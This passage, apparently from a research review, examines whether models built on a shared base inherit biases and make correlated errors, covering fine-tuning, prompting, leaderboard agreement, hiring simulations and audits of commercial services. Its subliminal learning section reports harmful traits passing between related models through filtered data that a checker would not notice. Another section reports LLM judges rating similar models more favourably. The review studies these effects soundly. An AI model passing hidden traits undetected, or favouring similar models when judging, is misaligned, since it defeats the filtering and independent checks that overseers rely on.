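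Inheritance was more likely when an attribute was harder to see than gender and strongly correlated with it in the fine-tuning data. The choice of base model stopped affecting the gap after about 512 fine-tuning photographs for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare condition might be in the range where the base model matters most.

Changing the mix of photographs used for fine-tuning greatly reduced the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a model fine-tuned on data with the same proportion wrongly reported bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that proportion to 30% in the fine-tuning data, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of AUROC. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, but AUROC fell from 88 to 85. Giving more weight to existing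 photographs, without collecting new ones, cut the gap from 45 points to 17 at the 40% setting.

Some of this gap came from the fine-tuning data, which was skewed towards men. The test therefore shows that better data can reduce the total bias, but not exactly how much of the inherited bias it removed.

Another experiment looked at objects that were rare in a base model's training data. Online pictures of household objects come mostly from richer places, and models trained on them do worse on objects from poorer homes. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two base models on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection showing homes around the world. They then tested the models on other Dollar Street pictures, counting an answer as correct if the right object was among the model's top five guesses. The model pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and the one pre-trained on a geographically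 diverse collection scored 13.1%. Raising the share of Dollar Street pictures to 20% lifted the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%.

Adding 13 pictures of the right kind improved the score more than changing the base model did. But the two changes could be combined, and the diverse base model might also have improved with the better data. Even the best score was too low to be useful.

These corrections also depended on knowing what was wrong. Wang and Russakovsky could adjust the number of women because someone had labelled each photograph by gender. A hospital could add annotated scans of patients without COVID-19 to its data only after someone had noticed that the annotations mattered.

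### Where language models get their biases

For language models, the fine-tuning data can cause more bias than the base model does. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they changed the base model by adding noise, using a method that strips out gender or other biases, or replacing its weights with random ones.

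These changes made little difference to the bias in occupations. Even after the researchers reduced the base model's bias, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to identify a male surgeon correctly as a female one. The pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same in models with no pre-training, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64.

A statistical analysis gave a similar result. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's success rate on women relative to men. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the correction method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

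This means that a fair base model does not guarantee fair products. It also affects claim B, because ten companies could each choose a different base model, fine-tune it on the same public biographies, and all end up with models that underrate women surgeons.

But the base model still mattered for toxicity. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain groups, such as gay or Jewish people, from the fine-tuning data. Models without pre-training then lost their previous pattern of bias (correlation 0.09), while pre-trained models kept nearly all of theirs (0.93). Fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the researchers suspect that it had learned this from insults on the web. Fine-tuning could do little to correct the association because the new data had no examples of the word.

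Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation hardly helped either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same when they repeated much of the study with BERT. They suspected that other words were revealing people's gender, so they used BERT to find words that it represented as similar to "he" or "she". Removing the 75 closest words that were common in the biographies reduced the pre-trained model's bias for every occupation. Their balancing experiment contradicts the claim in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a large effect.

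### When a flaw survives fine-tuning

Wang and Russakovsky think their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues mainly because the earlier study froze layers of the base model. Freezing explains only part of the difference, since Salman and colleagues also found flaws that survived full fine-tuning. Whether the new data contained any evidence against the flaw seems to matter as much. The studies mostly agree once both conditions are taken into account.

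| Misleading cue in the adaptation data | Base model frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The yellow square still causes errors | The square causes fewer errors; the word "gay" still counts as toxic |
| Present, but unrelated to the answer | The square causes some errors | The square no longer causes extra errors |
| Present, and linked to the answer less strongly than before | Not tested | Gender bias in photographs shrinks |
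| Present, and strongly linked to the answer | Not tested | Bias appears even without pre-training |

Balancing the biographies did not fix the bias, but it changed only the number of men and women in each occupation. The text of the biographies stayed the same, including any differences in how people write about male and female surgeons. The evidence that ordinary data can fix a flaw is strongest when the cue is simple, like a square, and the developer controls exactly where it appears.

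Rare cases are the most worrying because if a company's data contains no examples of them, fine-tuning may leave the base model's mistakes unchanged. This is how the ten radiology tools in the earlier example could all miss the same rare kind of image.

### Passing on a correction

Derivatives can also inherit improvements. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". It then fine-tuned the model on a different hate speech dataset without the penalty.

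In one test, the resulting model correctly accepted 81% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned these groups, compared with 73% for a model without the earlier correction. Applying the penalty directly to the new task gave 84%. The uncorrected model's score varied a lot between training runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On harmless tweets in African American English, the gain was smaller but steadier, from 78.8% to 81.2%.

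The benefit didn't always carry over. On a task that tests which person a pronoun refers to, the corrected model was slightly more biased than ordinary RoBERTa, though less biased than a model trained in the same two stages without the correction. Results also varied when one model was corrected for several biases at once.

Keeping more of a good base model doesn't ensure that a derivative will be good. Freezing the corrected model to preserve the improvement increased bias in two of three tests. On the tweets, the share correctly accepted fell to 65%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so its classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

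Jin and colleagues' findings are easier to reconcile with those of Steed and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Steed and colleagues altered the general base model before it had learned a task, whereas Jin and colleagues taught the model to avoid the misleading cue while it was learning a related task. This may make their correction more likely to last.

### Flaws that survive prompting

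Prompting may preserve even more of a base model's flaws than fine-tuning does. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters which person a pronoun referred to in sentences containing two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

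They measured this in the models' ordinary next-word predictions, then again after giving the models instructions, with and without examples. The correlation between the two patterns of bias was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at or above 0.90 even when they gave the models 20 to 100 examples, including ones that went against stereotypes. For other kinds of bias, in a question-answering test, the minimum correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

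A prompt can make a bias much less harmful even when the correlation is high, because correlation measures whether the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same, not its size. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Instructions alone cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22% to 10%, but that of Falcon 40B only from 29% to 28%.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared each model with itself, and made no claim about causes. Direct evidence for claim B would show that two prompted derivatives of one model share more bias than prompted versions of two different models. The difference might be small, because the biases of at least one model resembled the actual proportions of men and women in US jobs, which other models have probably learned too.

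### Traits that pass between related models

A derivative can also acquire a trait from another derivative. Cloud and colleagues described one form of this, subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

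According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study, traits passed from teacher to student mainly when both were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Students also produced harmful answers after training on numbers from a teacher that behaved harmfully, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

One hypothesis is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making a word more likely also makes an unrelated number more likely, and vice versa. Copies of the same model would share these entanglements, but a different model would not, so the numbers would carry a signal that affects closely related models much more than unrelated ones.

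This could matter because developers often train models on text written by other models, as the team building the teaching chatbot did. Someone checking that text for errors wouldn't notice a trait with no visible connection to the words. Two companies that removed different flaws from the same base model might reintroduce them by training on each other's outputs.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues tested it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the base model and training a small adjustment to its weights. A setting called the rank determines how complex the adjustment can be. In one set of tests with the model Qwen, 9% of answers mentioned wolves before fine-tuning. The share was still 9% at rank 4, rose to 50% at rank 32, and fell to 22% at rank 256. The effect did not appear with full fine-tuning.

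The effect also depended on giving the student a familiar prompt. Qwen mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the researchers used the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. A company that writes its own instructions for a product might therefore suppress the trait without knowing it was there. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. They couldn't examine the method behind the GPT-4.1 results because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

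Most of the traits in these experiments were also simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues see this as a limitation and want more research on complex traits. A model's preference for wolves is easy to detect by asking it about animals. It is unknown whether a habit such as overlooking a rare diagnosis could spread in the same way.

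## Error correlations across large sets of language models

Two models built on the same base model might have shared many of their mistakes even if their base models had been different. If unrelated models miss the same diagnoses, a hospital whose two diagnostic tools share a base model gains little by replacing one with a tool built on another company's model. To work out how much a shared base model adds to the overlap in mistakes (claim B), researchers need to know how often models with different bases fail on the same cases. Public leaderboards make this easy to study, because many record each model's answer to every question as well as its total score.

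### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also took 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

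When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Agreement was higher than the random baseline for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

Some of the pairs whose errors matched most closely were obviously related. When two Llama models from Meta both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of them seems to be a version of the other that can also process images. But the rate was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between those two.

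They then used a regression to estimate how much the agreement rate changes with each feature of a pair of models. The last row of the table combines their estimates for the case when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average models with no listed feature in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
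| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more for agreement than whether models came from the same company. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve.

At least part of the correlation between strong models' errors has a less worrying explanation. Weak models get easy questions wrong, often by guessing, so their errors are scattered. The questions that two strong models both get wrong are more likely to have a plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their answers will match. Kim and colleagues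 accept that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right and better models may be more likely to choose them.

### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Looking only at joint errors leaves out the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses every question, which they call CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

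**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the results. They use probabilities rather than top answers because two nearly identical models can have different top answers, for example if one favours option A by 51% to 49% and the other favours option B by the same margin.

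Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each question has k options, it is:

**p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)**

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. Independent models would both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If the two models give the same answer 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models would, and identical models that are always certain score 1.

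Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer to exclude models that were fine-tuned from one another or trained on each other's outputs. A company can still release a model built on a rival's base, but most of the remaining pairs presumably had separate bases, so something else must be making the better models alike. A preliminary analysis of the causes found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, might not be enough to produce more variety.

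### Similar models as judges and recruiters

Developers often use one language model as a judge to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating the judge's own answers as the answer key. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a perfect model scores only 80%, because it loses a mark wherever the judge is wrong. A weaker model gains marks wherever it makes the same mistake as the judge. In the simulation, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

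Goel and colleagues found similar favouritism when judges marked free-text answers using only their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A company therefore can't rely on a judge from a different developer to provide an independent check.

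Kim and colleagues also tested what correlated errors might do to job applicants. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 real job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 of these résumé-job pairs and subtracted their ratings from the models' to get each model's errors. The errors of any two models typically had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure is probably too high, because each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating. If the human is unusually harsh on one résumé, both models will seem to have overrated it. Two models with independent errors would show a correlation of 0.5 if the human's ratings were as noisy as theirs.

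The hiring simulation doesn't depend on this calculation. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. If all firms use one model, the same 75% of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms choose applicants at random, only 0.3% get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. That figure rose a little when all the models came from one company, or when the firms used the latest model from each company, but much less than when every firm used the same model.

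So existing models differed enough to prevent most of the exclusion caused by a single model, but they were far from independent. Some of the remaining exclusion may be reasonable, because the résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), and a consultant may be a poor candidate for a web development job whichever model is used.

A second simulation fixed the number of jobs and let applicants choose between offers. The results fitted Peng and Garg's theory, though this is perhaps less surprising because both worked on the study. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely if firms chose at random. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than randomly selected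 models but also more accurate. No firm in these simulations had fine-tuned a base model on its own hiring records, so the results don't show how much variety fine-tuning would create.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenged how both studies had measured excess agreement. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan had themselves helped establish the concern about monoculture. Garg co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped develop the original model of firms sharing a hiring algorithm.

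Their main objection is that the earlier baselines adjust for how good the models are but not for how hard the questions are, as in the blurred scans example. Suppose two unrelated models answer 200 questions. Each is right 90% of the time on the 100 easy questions and 50% of the time on the 100 hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total | Total expected from accuracy alone |
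|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 25 | 106 | 98 |
| Only one right | 18 | 50 | 68 | 84 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 25 | 26 | 18 |

Each model is 70% accurate overall, so a researcher who assumed their errors were independent would expect both to fail on 18 questions, but would find that both fail on 26. The correlation between their errors would be 0.19, entirely because some questions are harder than others for both models.

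Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, is a way to allow for this. In the version that Jo and colleagues used, the chance that a model gets a question right is:

**Φ(a × θ + d)**

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Two models with an ability of 0 each have a 90% chance of answering correctly when d = 1.28 and a 50% chance when d = 0, as in the table. The researchers estimate θ, d and a from the answers, subtract the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and check whether the differences are still correlated between models.

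Jo and colleagues measured error correlations in sets of 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. When the analysis treated all questions as equally difficult, the models' errors seemed strongly correlated, as in earlier work. When it allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

They also treated each answer option as a separate item, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Tempting wrong answers can make a big difference to the first measure that Kim and colleagues used. If one wrong option attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the average on HELM.

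Goel and colleagues had already concluded that question difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But they were asking whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity among better models, while Jo and colleagues were asking how similar models were overall. Difficulty could explain much of the overall similarity without explaining the rise.

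Whether a researcher should adjust for difficulty depends on what they want to know. It makes no difference to a patient whether three systems all miss her illness because it is hard to detect or because they share a base model. But the cause matters to a regulator considering whether to require hospitals to use different base models, since this wouldn't help with illnesses that are hard for every model to detect.

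### How a uniform pool hides its uniformity

Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, which can make the excess correlation look too small. Suppose ten copies of one model answer the 200 questions, and all ten get the same 140 right and the same 60 wrong. Item response theory would treat the 140 as extremely easy and the 60 as extremely hard. Those difficulty estimates would account for all of the agreement, so ten identical models would show no excess correlation.

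Jo and colleagues showed that how correlated models appear depends on which other models are analysed with them. They trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Analysed as a group on their own, the forests did not seem correlated, even though they all worked in the same way. They looked similar only after the researchers added 17 models of other types, which made errors on different people. OpenAI's models on HELM also seemed unrelated when analysed on their own, and more alike as other companies' models were added.

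The method tends to hide errors that all the models share, because it sets each question's difficulty to fit the pool's average performance. If every model unexpectedly fails a question, its estimated difficulty rises until the failure is expected. The analysis can therefore show that some models are more alike than others, but it is bad at showing that all of them are alike. Slightly negative correlations are also to be expected, since the differences between actual and predicted results on each question roughly cancel out across the pool.

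A more flexible null model can hide even more correlation. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the models seem to depend on each other, there is a null model under which they are independent. Two models' answers divide the questions into four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, each model's outcome is fixed, so no correlation remains. With m models, at most 2ᵐ types are needed. Such a null model just restates the data, but less extreme versions can look like reasonable statistics. When the researchers allowed models to have up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the unexplained correlations moved towards zero.

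The theorem allows for real shared failures, but it implies that the data alone can't determine which similarities need explaining. Someone has to decide in advance whether, for example, to attribute a weakness in chemistry shared by most models to the chemistry questions or to how people train models. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several defensible null models and a varied pool, then checking whether the conclusion still holds.

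When Jo and colleagues applied this to their own data, they could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or all alike. The results for the Hugging Face models were clearer. When the analysis allowed for two abilities instead of one, these models fell into two clusters that had little to do with accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to match the models' origins, such as shared contributors, model families or development methods. The researchers concluded that there was some real monoculture on that leaderboard.

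### Shared errors after adjusting for difficulty

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looks for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what question difficulty and a single skill score for each model would predict. Twenty-four models from ten families answered 500 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with the options moved to different letters.

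The largest pattern involved the answer letters and came mainly from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. Letter preferences could also inflate agreement on leaderboards, because two models that both favour "A" when they guess will often choose the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat one-third baseline for chance agreement for this reason. It reports that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models it tested all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, but with so few questions the result is only suggestive.

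Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions. The remaining excess correlation was just significant at the 5% level and seemed to come from a few closely related models. Of all 276 pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B had the two highest leftover correlations. When Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, the excess was no longer significant. Removing the same number of other models at random never had this effect.

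Closely related models failed together and models from different families mostly did not, which is roughly what claim B predicts. But the test could have missed a lot, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time. It also did not account for which wrong answer each model gave, and Ali narrowed the result to those two pairs after seeing the data.

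Questions that ask for a numerical estimate have no tempting wrong options that could lead several models to the same error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too big scores +1 and one ten times too small scores −1. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed this tendency, the average errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies.

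Difficulty alone should make errors larger without pushing them in the same direction, so the models probably share something more. This could be mistaken facts from similar training text or misleading wording in the questions. Errors in the answer key seem to explain only a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that teams mixing five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but no mixture did significantly better than the best team of copies.

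*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used the writing of 38 models to try to predict which of them would fail together. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and a program then compressed the answers. Compression exploits repeated patterns, so two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. To remove the effect of using the same characters equally often, the researchers also compressed scrambled versions of each answer and adjusted for the result.

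Pairs of models with fewer patterns in common also shared fewer mistakes on ten benchmarks. The score for excess shared failure fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. The link was weak (a correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. The sign reversed without the adjustment for scrambled text, so the finding depends on a technical choice. Differences in the meaning of the answers did little to predict shared failure, so a buyer can't rely on choosing two models whose answers seem different to avoid shared failures.

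Even the least similar pairs failed together more than the baseline predicted. The baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, which the researchers estimated from the other 36 models, but it uses each model's overall error rate and so ignores differences in question difficulty. Those differences could explain much of the remaining 0.086. They are less likely to explain the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs, since both faced the same benchmarks.

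### Shared mistakes in science

Tests written by specialists can reveal weaknesses that general benchmarks miss. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025), experts broke real research projects into tasks and wrote or checked 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 scored 86% on a popular general science benchmark but 60% on the paper's chemistry questions.

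The best models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between the scores of any two of them was above 0.8. This is weak evidence of a shared flaw, because some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-5 scored 85% at planning how to make a molecule and 23% at working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. Other models would probably score lower on the second task too, however they were trained.

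All four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals). Song and colleagues think similar training data and objectives are a plausible cause, but they didn't test this.

The study also includes two models built on the same base, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. One task was to judge whether a molecule satisfies a well-known set of rules for oral drugs. V3.1 was right 65% of the time, while R1, which reasons step by step before answering, was right every time. A shared base model therefore doesn't guarantee shared failures, at least where the base already contains the necessary knowledge and one derivative uses it better.

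### How much a shared base model adds

Most of the pairs in these studies had separately trained base models, so their agreement is mainly evidence of what the whole industry shares, such as web text, training methods and the benchmarks themselves. On Hugging Face, two average models from different companies and with different architectures chose the same wrong answer 39.8% of the time. The estimate rises to 54% for models that share both a company and an architecture. About two-thirds of this agreement above chance was therefore present when the models shared neither, although tempting wrong options probably account for some of it.

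A shared base model could account for more than the other third, because the regression had no variable for it. The Hugging Face list includes many fine-tuned or merged versions of a few models, mainly from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. "Architecture" was only the name of the software class that runs the model. Falcon3 has the same label as Llama, although it comes from another developer, and two derivatives of Phi-3-medium have a different label from Phi-3-medium. Such mislabelling usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

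Belonging to the same model family is also an imperfect proxy for sharing a foundation model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors, but a family usually includes models of several sizes, and developers often pre-train each size separately. A small Qwen model and a large one may therefore have less in common than two companies' fine-tuned versions of the large one.

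All of this evidence is also observational. Derivatives of one base model are often similar in size, age and accuracy, and their makers may have fine-tuned them on the same public data. The image experiments with one base model or five avoided these problems by keeping the models' training data and accuracy the same. A similar comparison may be possible with models already on the leaderboard. For instance, one contributor released versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that all have "Gutenberg-Doppel" in their names, which suggests that they share a fine-tuning recipe. If each of these shares more mistakes with other derivatives of its own base than with the other three, the base model probably matters more than the fine-tuning.

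## Evidence from simulated markets and deployed systems

If models derived from one base model fail together, the harm depends on how many products share that base and whether the same people rely on them. Benchmark scores measure neither. Public records show which open models developers build on, and researchers have audited commercial services and run simulations of markets full of AI traders.

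### Which base models developers build on

On Hugging Face, developers can record which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own, and the whole tree contained 147 models over five generations.

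The most popular base models change quickly. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. February 2026 may have been an unusual month, since the report puts Qwen's share at "40% or more" from May 2025 to March 2026.

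Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's 2026 report, puts the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, which is 4.7 times the number for Llama, and the number of derivatives of Google's models at 82,506. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Fortune (2026) describes how more derivatives can attract more users, some of whom then make their own. This is the same path dependency that Fishman and Hancox-Li saw in transformers.

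These figures are a poor guide to how many products share a base model. Qwen is a family of models in many sizes, so two Qwen derivatives may have different bases. A compressed copy that nobody downloads counts as much as a model used in a thousand clinics. The figures also leave out companies that build on closed models such as GPT or Claude, since those that only write prompts have no model to upload. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site already had more than 2 million public models in 2025, so Qwen derivatives are less than a tenth of the models there.

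Laufer and colleagues also measured how alike related models were by comparing their metadata, the short records that list a model's licence, languages and task. Models from one family were more alike than random pairs, and siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. If every developer made random changes, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have changed in its own way. Developers seem to make many of the same changes instead, such as dropping support for languages other than English.

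Part of this resemblance may come from the records, because siblings can both have a tag naming their parent, while the parent has no such tag. Two models with similar metadata, such as the same licence and language, can still make completely different mistakes, so the finding doesn't show that siblings fail together (claim B).

Flaws may be difficult to trace through these trees. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A hospital that adopts a model several generations down may struggle to find out what people already know about the base model's weaknesses.

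### When every commercial service fails

The best evidence on commercial products comes from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used an earlier audit of nine systems sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. The auditors had run three competing services on each of 11 public datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The tasks were to recognise emotions in faces, recognise spoken commands, and judge whether text was positive or negative.

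The last column of the table shows the rate of joint failure that independence predicts.

| Dataset | Task | Best service's error rate | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | Faces | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| AFNET | Faces | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| EXPW | Faces | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| FER+ | Faces | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| DIGIT | Speech | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
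| FLUENT | Speech | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| AMNIST | Speech | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| WAIMAI | Text | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| SHOP | Text | 7.8% | 3.9% | 0.09% |
| IMDB | Text | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| YELP | Text | 4.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than independence predicts. The ratio H runs from about 3 for IMDB to more than 200 for FLUENT and AMNIST, but those last two values mean little because the rate expected under independence is so close to zero. A more useful measure is the chance that both other services also fail someone whom the best service fails, which was roughly 40% to 70% on most of the datasets. Trying a competitor therefore helped in many cases, but much less than one might hope.

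An improvement in one service did not reduce the number of texts that all three got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 correctly classified texts. Amazon corrected 78 texts that all three services had misclassified, but it began to misclassify 78 others that both competitors were already getting wrong.

Toups and colleagues found a similar pattern whenever a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point. On average, only 10% of the improvement came from cases that both competitors got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected. We would expect roughly this if some cases are just harder, since a mistake that only one service makes is probably easier to fix. It still matters to customers, because a company can report steady progress while the people all the services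 get wrong see little of it.

Difficulty explains at least some of the joint failures. Ten people labelled each face in FER+, and the services were more likely to all fail on faces that these people disagreed about. But the services also all failed on some faces that almost everyone labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could produce the results only if about a quarter of cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider this extreme, though it doesn't seem impossible for blurry faces or noisy recordings.

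The study could not test whether shared base models caused any of the failures, because the companies disclose too little about how their services work. All nine services might have had separate base models, or several might have shared one. The inputs were also standard test data rather than customer requests, so the study measured deployed systems but did not observe any harm to their users.

### Doctors who miss the same cases

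Toups and colleagues did a similar analysis of 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or benign. They compared two well-known dermatology models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists. Both pairs made the same mistakes more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the doctors did so more than the models. A second doctor's opinion may therefore be less independent of the first doctor's than a second model's output is of the first model's.

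However, the models' joint failures were less evenly distributed across skin tones than the doctors'. For patients with the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often for those with the lightest skin. The doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone, although they were more alike than the models for every group. If a clinic replaced two such doctors with two such models, fewer of its patients might get the same wrong answer twice, but a larger share of those who did could have dark skin.

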